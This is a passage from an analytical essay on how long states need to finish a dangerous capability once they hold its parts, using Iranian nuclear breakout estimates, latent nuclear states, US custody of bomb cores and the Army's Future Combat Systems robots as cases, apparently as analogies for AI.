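| 0.3% | 1,331 SWU | 1,502 SWU |

Lowering the assumed enrichment of the waste from 20 per cent to 0.3 per cent adds 767 SWU, and raising the target to 93 per cent adds another 171. The waste assumption therefore accounts for about four fifths of the difference.

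Both figures are valid. A country in a hurry would choose the wasteful method, because it would produce enough uranium for a first bomb sooner and could put the waste, still enriched to 20 per cent, back through the centrifuges later. A country that wanted as many bombs as possible from the stock would work more slowly and end up with about 293 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent instead of 252. The lower figure suits an analyst looking for the shortest plausible gap.

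Breakout time, a measure some researchers now want to copy for AI, is the enrichment work left for one bomb divided by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. Goldston estimates that a single cascade of 175 IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced Iranian model, does 912 separative work units (SWU) a year. Iran's stock of enriched uranium would supply nine bombs at about 63 SWU each, so one cascade could make the material for a bomb every 25 days. With Holdren's estimate of 110 to 140 SWU per bomb, it would take 44 to 56 days. Even the slower estimate leaves too little time for sanctions to work.

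These are theoretical minimum times. David Albright, a former UN inspector, and Sarah Burkhard warn in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that calculations for ideal cascades seriously underestimate how long Iran would need, because its cascades are far from ideal and its centrifuges break. They correct for this with computer simulations and operating data.

### From a year to a week

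In autumn 2013, Albright and Burkhard's institute put Iran's breakout time at little more than a month. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives two to three months for the same period. Iran then accepted an interim deal, under which it stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and diluted or converted its existing 20 per cent stock.

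The full nuclear deal of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016. It limited Iran to 5,060 working IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, and to 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. US officials said this lengthened the breakout time to a year.

The formula gives about the same answer. Making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from the permitted stock, topped up with natural uranium, takes about 3,900 SWU if the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. With 5,060 centrifuges each supplying about 0.8 SWU a year, or about 4,050 in total, the job takes nearly twelve months.

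The close match is partly luck, because the simple calculation ignores the inefficiency of real cascades and the centrifuges Iran had put in storage. Albright and Burkhard's more careful calculation gives 12.4 months if Iran brought back only IR-1s, but seven or eight months if it also reinstalled about 1,000 of the better IR-2m centrifuges from storage. They thought Iran would probably do so early in a breakout, but the US government's estimate left those machines out. The deal's best-known number therefore depended on an assumption about centrifuges that Iran had stored rather than destroyed.

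President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the main limits for more than a year, then began to exceed them one at a time. It passed the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit in July 2019, stopped observing any limit on the number of centrifuges in January 2020, and reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025, *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*).

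US estimates of breakout time shortened as the limits broke down. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official's estimate of as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
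| Autumn 2013, before any deal | 1 to 1.6 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| Mid-2014, under the interim deal | About 2 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| January 2016, under the full deal | 12 months (7 to 8 with the stored IR-2ms) | US government; Albright and Burkhard |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week | State Department |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | Defense Intelligence Agency |

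Two changes caused the fall after 2019, and one was faster enrichment. By Lincy and Milhollin's cautious estimate, Iran's production centrifuges could do about 47,000 SWU a year by May 2025, nearly twelve times as much as under the deal. Starting from only the small stock the deal allowed, those centrifuges would still have needed about a month to make 25 kilograms of bomb material.

Iran's stock of uranium had also changed. On Lincy and Milhollin's assumptions, producing the same 25 kilograms from the 60 per cent uranium takes about 120 SWU, which is about a day's work for all the centrifuges together. Engineers would have needed longer in practice, because they would have had to prepare the cascades and some machines would have performed badly. But as in the invented example of the ten components, Iran had less work left and could do it much faster.

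### Making the material and building the bomb

To build a weapon, a country with enough weapon-grade uranium gas still has to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, and surround the core with explosives that compress it evenly. Holdren reports that respectable estimates for this work range from a month to a year. A leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 put the time to a finished bomb at about two years.

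A country that enriches uranium first and builds the device afterwards needs the sum of the two times, but if it does both at once, it needs only the longer of the two. When negotiators finished the deal in 2015, US intelligence thought that Iran would need about a year to build the device and could work on it while enriching. With a breakout time of a year as well, the whole project would have taken about a year.

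By the spring of 2022 breakout time was down to a week, but a State Department official still estimated that building the device would take about a year. On those official figures, the time to a finished bomb had hardly changed. Supporters of the deal had celebrated the longer breakout time and critics had called it too short, but breakout time does not include building the device, which was the slower job.

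Breakout time still deserved attention, because enrichment is the part that outsiders can watch. Centrifuge plants are large, and inspectors visited the known ones. Work on the explosives and electronics can be done in a laboratory, and Albright and Burkhard warn that once Iran had the uranium for a bomb, outsiders might see nothing more until it tested one. Iran could also do the hidden work first, and would then need only to enrich the uranium and turn it into metal components. The IAEA estimates that making the components would take one to three weeks.

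The Arms Control Association objected in 2020 that one bomb of an untested design would be little use as a deterrent, so Iran would want several, and making the material for them would take longer and give others more chance to notice. This was a good argument when Iran had no uranium enriched above 5 per cent. By June 2025, Lincy and Milhollin estimated that Iran might be able to enrich enough uranium for five bombs in about a week.

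Analysts also disagree about how enriched uranium must be to count as enough for a weapon. Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, points out that uranium enriched to 60 per cent can already be used in a bomb. A Nagasaki-type bomb redesigned for it might need about twice as much uranium as one using weapons-grade material, and would be heavier. By Lyman's estimate, Iran's stock would then make six or seven bombs, instead of nine or ten with further enrichment. Holdren thinks a simple design might need four times as much uranium for the same yield, which would make it too heavy for a missile. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, counted the gap as already closed because the material was usable, while the US government was still reporting a breakout time of a week.

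### What the extra months were for

Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the one-year goal was meant to leave enough time for an international response if Iran moved to build weapons. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the one-year figure had also helped explain and sell the deal.

No government had to use the year that way, because Iran never made a dash for a bomb. Iran shortened its breakout time in steps, which it announced to the IAEA beforehand. Between the first breach of the enrichment limit in July 2019 and the one-week breakout estimate of March 2022, other governments had 32 months to respond instead of the 12 they had planned for, but they did not restore the limits.

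Inspectors reported Iran's breaches as they happened, but governments struggled to decide how to respond. The Arms Control Association described the breaches as pressure for relief from the sanctions that the United States had reimposed when it left the deal, and Iran said it would return to compliance if it got that relief. Each step was also small enough to leave some time before the next. Governments that had prepared for a sudden breakout had no agreed response to gradual breaches.

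Even if everyone had kept to the deal, the one-year breakout time would not have lasted, because the limits that produced it were due to start expiring in January 2026.

State Department officials said that a new agreement returning Iran to the old limits would lengthen its breakout time but not restore the full year, because Iranian engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* similarly notes that Iran can ship out uranium and remove machines but keeps what it learned by using them. Building and running a component can shorten the gap permanently, even if its owner later gives it up.

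### How a short gap invited attack

In 2020 the Arms Control Association warned that focusing on breakout time could create the impression that a country must be stopped before it has enough material for one bomb, which governments might use to justify a military strike. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined about a week later.

Iran had not taken the final step. US intelligence agencies believed that it had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and a public assessment in 2025 still said that it was not building a nuclear weapon. By that account, Iran had held back for more than twenty years. According to *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), US intelligence thought Iran was content to stay at the threshold, hoping that this would deter Israel and the United States. Israel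 saw the capability as a growing threat to its existence. PISM concludes that the war seems to show the "folly" of Iran's policy.

The gap test helps explain why restraint did not protect Iran. If a country can finish enriching uranium to weapons grade in under a week, almost any response that begins after it decides to do so will come too late. A rival must then either trust the country to keep holding back or attack while it still is. Critics of weaponless deterrence described a similar danger, in which a country bombs the sites its enemy would need to rebuild nuclear weapons.

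One case cannot prove that Iran's short breakout time caused the attack. Israel might have struck a country with a longer breakout time if it thought the opportunity was good enough. But nobody bombed Iran's enrichment plants while the deal was holding breakout time at a year. By June 2025, Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the deal's limit, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), a joint British, French and German statement.

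The attack may also have weakened the case for restraint inside Iran. PISM expects some influential factions to decide that staying at the threshold has failed and that only finished weapons would deter another attack. If those factions prevail, the strikes will have lengthened the gap but also led Iran to abandon restraint sooner.

### Losing sight of the uranium

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in the Miami Herald, the US estimate of the time Iran would need to finish a bomb rose from 3–6 months before the strikes to 9–12 months after them. Other estimates varied widely. PISM reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could restore its nuclear capabilities in three to four months, while the CIA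 thought a first warhead would take at least one to two years.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war in which they killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April. After two months, US intelligence had not changed its estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. The American strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, and Iran still had its enriched uranium, probably in tunnels too deep for US bombs to reach.

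Killing scientists may have added some delay that is not included in the estimates. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", because a team that has lost its most experienced members may build a bomb that does not work.

With the known plants damaged, the main worry is a secret plant. Iran Watch, the website that published Lincy and Milhollin's timetable, has calculated how long hidden plants of different sizes would need to make enough material for five bombs. These times exclude building the plant and installing the machines.

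| Starting material | 3,132 centrifuges | 1,044 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| 60% uranium | 15 days | 45 days |
| 5% uranium | 153 days | 473 days |
| Natural uranium | 496 days | 1,535 days |

A small plant is easier to hide, and the table shows that Iran would lose little time by using one if it started with uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The smaller plant would add a month, compared with nearly three years if Iran started with natural uranium. Goldston's single cascade would be smaller still, and at about one square metre per machine, its centrifuges would cover less floor than a tennis court.

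Iran may already have the centrifuges. Inspectors have not been able to monitor its centrifuge production since February 2021. Iran Watch estimates that if Iran had made just 10 per cent more centrifuges than it installed at its declared plants, it would have had more than 1,300 advanced ones to spare.

The table also shows why the stockpile is important in negotiations. If Iran diluted its 60 per cent uranium to 5 per cent, a secret plant would need about ten times as long. That could restore much of the lost time without another attack, as long as inspectors confirmed that Iran had diluted all of it. In March 2026, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he had offered to dilute the material. In June, AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) described a draft memorandum that would require at least dilution.

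By November the talks had stalled over the stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran also refuses to send the uranium abroad, as its security chief repeated in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Nobody outside Iran can confirm where all of the uranium is. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board that inspectors had been unable to track the stock for a year and a half. Inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites, and in the previous quarter they visited only Bushehr.

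For the gap test, the loss of inspection could cancel much of what the bombing gained. Suppose Iran now needs nine months to build a bomb. Inspectors who raised the alarm in the first month would have given other governments eight months to respond, but without them the first sign of a secret plant might not come until month eight, leaving only one. Intelligence agencies may well notice sooner, since the 2025 strikes showed that Israel had thoroughly penetrated the nuclear programme. But evidence from spies is harder to share than an inspector's report, and governments that do not trust the source may take longer to agree on what it means.

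The threat of further attacks is also keeping the inspectors out. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the US president is threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. The United States and its allies reply that there is no technical obstacle to letting the inspectors in. Iran has reason to fear that information about its sites could help someone choose targets, but the lack of inspections also makes its enemies worry about what it might be doing there.

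The IAEA is also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

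## Countries that stopped short of a finished nuclear weapon

About thirty countries have acquired the means to make bomb material, and most of them, including Iran, never built a bomb. Some have held back for half a century. *Nuclear latency* is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make them. A government is *hedging* if it deliberately keeps this ability so that it could build a weapon later.

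### Counting latent states

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32. Both totals include the 10 countries that went on to get nuclear weapons, which leaves 21 or 22 that stopped short of a weapon.

Both pairs treat a country as latent if it has a working plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium, the other main bomb material. Fuhrmann and Tkach began with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, since a country without one was very unlikely to build anything more advanced. They then searched trade journals, news reports and official records for plants. They listed a plant if two independent sources reported it, but ruled out a country only if at least five sources indicated that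 it had never pursued one. That removed 38 countries and left 31.

A country needs only one laboratory to count among the 31. About 40 per cent of the plants on the list are laboratories, and Yugoslavia qualifies although its plants could make only small amounts of plutonium. Some of the 31 countries were therefore years from a bomb.

The difference between 31 and 32 probably comes from a borderline case or a revision, since the definitions are similar. The 2015 paper lists 241 plants, while the version described in Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253.

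Older counts varied much more because they measured general industrial strength. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, reviews one that found 34 countries capable of building a bomb in 1982 and an update that found 48 in 1992. Both relied on indicators such as steel and nitric acid production. They credited any country that assembled cars and made radios or televisions with having specialists in explosives and electronics. The update also assumed that anyone could buy uranium. It did not count North Korea as capable in 1992, although the country had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor. A later index ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

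Working out what governments wanted is harder than counting their plants. Whitlark and Mehta report that 17 of their 22 unarmed countries had a weapons programme at some point, and that the other five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had only energy programmes. But Fuhrmann describes Spain as a hedger. In 1973, the Spanish government gave the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, a study showing that it could build a weapon quickly. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence agencies and scholars have often made the opposite mistake, seeing an intention to build weapons where a government had little or no such desire.

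Ten of the 31 latent countries built nuclear weapons, the other 21 stopped short, and no country without latency built any. These figures don't show whether latency encourages governments to arm or satisfies them without a weapon. A country cannot make its own bomb without first acquiring the means to produce the material, so every country that makes its own weapons passes through latency, whatever effect latency has on its wishes.

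Countries also choose whether to become latent. Whitlark and Mehta find that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity are associated with latency, while energy needs generally are not. The first three factors could also affect whether a country builds a bomb. For example, an American ally might build an enrichment plant because it has a dangerous neighbour, but stop there because the United States protects it. The alliance would explain its restraint, but in the data it would look as if latency had been enough.

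### Japan, India and Sweden

Japan has been close to a bomb for decades without building one. In 1977, a team led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter listed it among nine countries that could make one within a year. In 1999, the US Defense Intelligence Agency also estimated that Japan would need no more than a year.

Several things have held Japan back. The United States has promised to defend it, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Japan has ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and international inspectors visit its nuclear plants. It imports the uranium for its reactors, and suppliers could stop selling to it if it started making weapons. Public memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki makes a bomb hard to propose, and since 1967 the government's policy has been not to make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them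 into the country.

Because these restraints overlap, Japan's history cannot show which of them matters most. The alliance may soon provide a test, because President Trump has previously endorsed the idea of a Japanese bomb. If Japan stopped trusting American protection, its restraint would depend more on its treaty commitments and domestic opposition.

RSIS's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026) uses Japan to argue that controlling a country's intentions matters more than controlling its latency, or capacity to build a weapon. Japan's record of restraint supports this, but good intentions do not lengthen the time a country would need to finish a weapon.

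India held back with far fewer outside constraints. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri had reluctantly accepted a nuclear explosives project after India's 1962 war with China and China's first nuclear test two years later. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device it called peaceful, then did not test again for 24 years. It had refused to join the NPT, so it had not promised to stay unarmed, and no nuclear power had pledged to defend it.

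After its 1974 test, India held back from building weapons or testing again in large part because of domestic politics and the expected consequences. Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for the test, ended its nuclear assistance, and other exporters tightened their rules. Prime Minister Morarji Desai opposed nuclear weapons, and Indira Gandhi considered another test in the early 1980s but dropped the idea. But as Pakistan moved closer to a bomb, her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, reportedly ordered weapons to be built in the late 1980s, roughly a decade before India tested again.

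Outsiders were watching mainly for a test. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations at India's test site, and US officials pressed India to stop. In 1998 a new government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had campaigned for nuclear weapons, held tests within two months of taking office. This time American analysts missed the preparations. Pakistan held its own tests less than three weeks later.

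India's nuclear laboratories had also come to have an interest in building a weapon. Sagan cites research by Itty Abraham, who found that the laboratories' poor record in producing electricity encouraged them to lobby for weapons. An organisation set up to build a component may push to finish the weapon in order to justify its own existence.

In June 1958, CIA analysts thought that France, Canada and Sweden were the only countries without nuclear weapons that could get them within five years. France tested a bomb in 1960. The Swedish government put off deciding whether to build one and funded "protection research", officially to learn how to defend the country against nuclear attack. Much of this work would also have been useful for building a bomb, which kept the option open.

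Nuclear weapons became less attractive to Sweden during the 1960s. The governing Social Democrats were divided over them, and military planners realized that a nuclear force would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons. Sweden was neutral, but its leaders had some reason to expect Western help against a Soviet attack. The country signed the NPT in 1968 and then wound down its weapons research.

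Yet in 1977 Wohlstetter's team listed Sweden as within a year of a bomb. If they were right, Sweden had given up its programme without losing the ability to finish quickly, because it still had a civilian nuclear industry. But restarting the programme had become politically harder. A government that wanted a bomb would have had to break or leave a treaty, deceive or expel inspectors, and reopen an argument that opponents of the bomb had won.

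### How far away is a "virtual" weapon state?

Sagan doubts that such countries were as close to a bomb as people often assume. In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons and could do so if they had the necessary uranium or plutonium. Greenpeace left out the condition and reported that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons in several months. ElBaradei later warned that another 20 or 30 countries might become "virtual nuclear weapon States" if more of them built their own fuel plants, but some writers treated this as a count of countries that already had that status.

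Estimates of the remaining work also vary widely. Wohlstetter's team assumed that its nine countries already had access to bomb material, and thought they could build and test a weapon within a year by working on all the steps at the same time. A 2006 study led by Robert Harney listed 196 tasks in making a uranium weapon. It estimated almost five years for a crash programme starting with uranium concentrate, and about four for a country that already had a prototype enrichment plant.

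The countries Harney considers have more work left, because they must still produce the bomb material. But Sagan thinks such estimates could be too long or too short, since they draw on American experience. A poorer country with a badly run programme might take longer. It might also finish sooner, by skipping much of the testing that American designers considered normal or by secretly starting on the weapon before the uranium was ready.

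How long a country needs to finish a nuclear weapon depends as much on the kind of weapon it wants as on where it starts. Outside observers often say that Japan could make one in six months to a year. An internal Japanese study, reportedly carried out after North Korea's 2006 test, put the time at three to five years. The longer estimate was for a warhead small enough to fit on a missile, which would also require a new type of reactor and a larger reprocessing plant. A single crude device would take much less work.

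Sagan's objection is a good reason to distrust long lists of countries said to be months from a bomb, but it does not justify using the longest estimate in the gap test. Iraq's government was corrupt and frightened officials exaggerated their progress, yet inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that the country's secret programme was much closer to a weapon than the CIA had thought.

### Latency as a deterrent

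Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter of his book *Influence Without Arms*, describes how a country can use nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb it doesn't yet have, to discourage attack or win support from allies. It can threaten to build nuclear weapons if others harm its interests (deterrence by proliferation). For example, President Nasser of Egypt declared in 1961 that his country would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. A country can also threaten to build a bomb during a war and then use it (deterrence by delayed attack), or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one (deterrence by doubt).

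The weakness of stopping short is the time it takes to finish a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to make one by April 1991. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the commander of the American-led coalition, worried that Iraq might already have a bomb. The coalition attacked anyway and had freed Kuwait by the end of February 1991. An attacker that expects to win before the bomb is ready has little reason to fear it. Its leader may also care less about a danger that a successor will face.

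Latency deters better when a country needs less time to finish a weapon. Fuhrmann argues that a working enrichment or reprocessing plant strengthens deterrence because it leaves an attacker less time to prevent a bomb, and because a government would be unlikely to accept the plant's expense and political consequences unless it was serious about keeping the option to build one. Latency also deters only when the stakes are high. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in 2006, nobody had reason to expect Japan to build nuclear weapons in response.

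A hedging government therefore has the same reason to shorten its gap as countries would under weaponless deterrence. The political scientist Tristan Volpe thinks a government can shorten the gap too much, because once a country is very close to a bomb, others may see it as certain to build one and ignore its promises to stop.

Fuhrmann agrees that reassurance is essential when a country threatens to build a bomb. Rivals who think it will build one anyway gain nothing by leaving it alone, and may decide to attack its nuclear plants or start their own weapons programme. He and Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants to stop it from getting weapons. Reassurance may also fail to stop a rival from seeking a bomb if that rival is more afraid of another country. North Korea probably expected its 2006 test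 to make South Korea want a bomb, but it was more worried about the United States.

Fuhrmann tested the theory with 20 case studies and statistical models. He reports in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons* (2025) that countries with these plants had fewer crises, and their rivals were less likely to arm, if their programmes were "restrained". A programme is unrestrained if leaders have decided to build a bomb, made it a high priority with broad domestic support, and don't intend to turn back. The same plants in an unrestrained programme deterred conflict less reliably and brought a risk of attacks and arms races.

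The statistical evidence that latency itself protects a country is mixed. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that between 1945 and 2000, countries with nuclear latency were nearly 40 per cent less likely to be targeted in a military dispute than similar countries without it. They called this finding preliminary and said more work was needed to show that latency was the cause. Whitlark and Mehta conclude from their own research that the deterrent benefits may be overstated.

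Iran shows how hard it is to meet the condition of restraint. In April 2025, two months before Israel attacked, Fuhrmann noted that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build nuclear weapons. US intelligence agencies disagreed. Fuhrmann's definition of restraint depends on what a country's leaders have decided, but rivals have to act on their own judgment of that decision.

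### When civilians held the cores

The United States once divided custody of its own bombs between a civilian agency and the military. Its early weapons could not produce a nuclear explosion without a removable core of nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put all atomic weapons in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes how the military gradually took over custody during the next 13 years.

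The generals argued that soldiers could not rely on weapons they had never handled, and that divided control could cause a fatal delay in an emergency. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, because he considered custody a proper function of civilian government.

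However, the military was already doing much of the work. At one storage site, about 500 military personnel guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons alongside 11 commission employees, so by 1950 it was hard to argue that soldiers lacked the skill.

The Korean War then led to a compromise. Truman let the military keep bombs without cores in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers, while the commission kept the cores in the United States, ready to be flown out. The remaining delay before a bomb could be used was probably little more than the time needed to get the president's approval, fly the core overseas and insert it. The first exception to this separation came less than a year later.

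| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Summer 1950 | The military takes bombs without cores overseas |
| April 1951 | Truman releases a small number of cores, which go to Guam |
| June 1953 | Eisenhower lets the military have a core for each bomb at some overseas bases and on ships |
| 1955 | Bombs above 600 kilotons go to military bases, but the commission keeps custody of them |
| February 1957 | Military officers act as the commission's custodians for these large bombs |
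| February 1959 | Eisenhower transfers the large bombs at military bases too |

Custody gave the civilians less influence than they had hoped. Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman, thought custody would let him advise the president before any transfer. When he learned of the military's request in April 1951, he called the White House and found that Truman had already decided to approve it.

Most of the later changes responded to practical complaints. A practice alert in June 1955 exposed potentially serious delays in handing over the weapons. Crews had to install the core of a large bomb before loading the bomb into an aircraft. If they loaded the bomb before the president had released the core, they had to unload it to install the core. If the aircraft had to leave an endangered base before then, it carried an incomplete weapon and had to land before it could attack. Defense Secretary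 Charles Wilson also worried that a civilian custodian's presence aboard a warship might reveal to an enemy that the ship carried nuclear weapons.

These delays hindered authorised as well as unauthorised use. The commission could have treated them as the purpose of the arrangement, but the military's need for speed counted for more as fear of a surprise attack grew. Separate custody also became much harder to manage as the stockpile increased from about 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 12,000 in 1959.

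When designers sealed the core inside the weapon, they removed the last technical basis for having a civilian keep the core in another building. For some weapons, a custodian could instead hold back the arming plug, a small part the weapon needed to detonate. American custodians did this with weapons intended for NATO allies. Their three controls on the Nike Hercules, an air defence missile, included keeping its arming plug and the igniters for its motor.

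Bombs on fast-reacting aircraft were harder to control. By 1960 some allied squadrons kept two planes ready to take off within 15 minutes, and an American custodian had to keep control of any bomb on board. Congressman Chet Holifield accepted that a guard could control a bomb while the plane was on the ground, but argued that the United States would lose possession of it if the plane took off.

Electronic locks offered a way to control a nuclear weapon without withholding one of its parts. In July 1961, according to a document summary in OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, the Pentagon official Marvin Stern proposed mechanical and electronic devices to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. The electronic version was still years from completion. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, later known as permissive action links, to be installed on American nuclear weapons in NATO.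 A crew could then have a complete weapon but could not arm it without a code.

Like the old system, the locks guarded against a rogue officer or an ally acting alone. They avoided the flights and loading delays, so commanders had less reason to object. But sending a code takes far less time than flying a core across an ocean, so anyone hoping to change the president's mind would have to do it before the code went out.

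## The Future Combat Systems program

American crews could quickly insert the core into an early nuclear bomb because designers had built the bomb to take it. The US Army did not know whether its parts would work together when it began developing Future Combat Systems (FCS) in May 2003. It wanted a whole brigade of new crewed vehicles, drones, sensors, missiles and ground robots, connected by a wireless network that nobody had yet built. The Defense Department cancelled the program in 2009, when its estimated cost was $159 billion. By then, the Army had prototypes of many of the parts but had not assembled them into a working brigade.

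RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), an Army-commissioned history, describes FCS as the largest and most ambitious acquisition program the Army had planned. An FCS brigade was to reach a distant war within 96 hours, in vehicles of under 20 tons that would fit inside C-130 transport aircraft. Vehicles that light could not carry enough armour to survive heavy fire, so their crews would have to find the enemy and shoot first. They would rely on the network to do this, which made it part of the vehicles' protection as well as the means of controlling the robots.

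The Army's *FCS 18+1+1 White Paper* (2004) lists 18 systems: eight crewed vehicles, four classes of drone, three classes of ground robot, a family of ground sensors and two unattended weapons. The smallest robot, made by iRobot, weighed less than 30 pounds and could search tunnels and buildings. One version of Lockheed Martin's 2.5-ton MULE would carry infantry equipment, another would clear mines, and a third would carry a gun and an antitank weapon. The largest robot was BAE Systems' Armed Robotic Vehicle, about the size of a large pickup truck. *Robots are fearless* (McHale, 2006) describes one version that would scout ahead, with a cannon for self-defence, and another that would attack with missiles, a cannon and a machine gun.

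The Army wanted the complete system quickly and did not set up FCS to test withholding autonomy for safety, so the program's history is poor evidence about restraint. It is much better evidence about the gap between having the components and having the complete system, because the Army divided a dangerous capability into parts, paid different companies to develop them, and tried to join them while auditors recorded the results.

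### How the Army divided up autonomy

Boeing, with its subcontractor SAIC, was the "lead system integrator". It helped choose the other contractors and was responsible for making their products work together. By 2007 those products included about 100 software subsystems, according to *Reducing Technology Risk in Acquisition Programs* (Cole and Zanini, 2007), a briefing by two of the program's deputy managers.

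General Dynamics Robotic Systems developed the Autonomous Navigation System, a package of software, cameras, laser scanners and radar that sensed the ground ahead. Engineers planned to fit it to the MULE and the Armed Robotic Vehicle so that the vehicles could drive semi-autonomously. It would also let crewed vehicles follow a leader.

Finding targets was a separate job. The Armed Robotic Vehicle would carry cameras and a laser on a telescoping mast, and recognition software would pick out likely targets from the images. Other software would combine reports from many sensors and match each target with a weapon. The radios that carried this information came from two other military programs, which FCS managers did not control.

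Reviewers measured progress with technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that NASA devised. At level 5, a technology works in a laboratory but may not have the size or shape of the finished product. At level 6, engineers have tested a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 7 they have tested one in realistic operating conditions. The Defense Department wanted critical technologies to reach at least level 6 before full development began. RAND reports these scores from independent review teams:

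| Component | 2004 | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target recognition for ground vehicles | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Matching sensors with weapons | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| Cooperation between ground robots | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Managing data from many sensors | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Main vehicle radio | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rules for routing data through a moving network | 5 | 5 | 5 (carried over from 2005) |

The Army was more optimistic. *Defense Acquisitions* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, used the Army's ratings. The Army rated 40 of 44 critical technologies at level 6 or above in January 2009, compared with 36 in the independent reviews. One disagreement was over target recognition, which the Army had already moved up to level 6. Outsiders who relied on the developer's ratings would have thought the parts were closer to ready than they were.

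Another technology, for identifying friendly soldiers on foot, scored only 4 in 2004, and the program later removed it from its list of critical technologies. A robot choosing its own targets near American infantry would have needed something like it.

These ratings did not list autonomous navigation separately, although the robots could not drive themselves without it. The National Academies' *Operational and Technical Requirements*, part of a 2002 study of unmanned ground vehicles by a National Research Council committee, reported general agreement that travelling from one point to another without help was a key, if not the key, to future ground robots. In *Review of Current UGV Efforts*, the same committee examined an Army project on robots that follow a leader. It thought the project would probably meet its own goals, but that some of the technology such robots needed would not reach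 level 6 by 2006.

Later tests support a cautious view. In a 2008 experiment at White Sands Missile Range, the navigation system met its goal of 55 kilometres an hour, but under remote control. It also followed a leader at various speeds and distances, which is easier than finding a route because the leader has already shown that a vehicle can get through. The program had scheduled its autonomous navigation software for the third of four main software releases, and in March 2009 its engineers were still working on the second.

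### Who would have decided to fire

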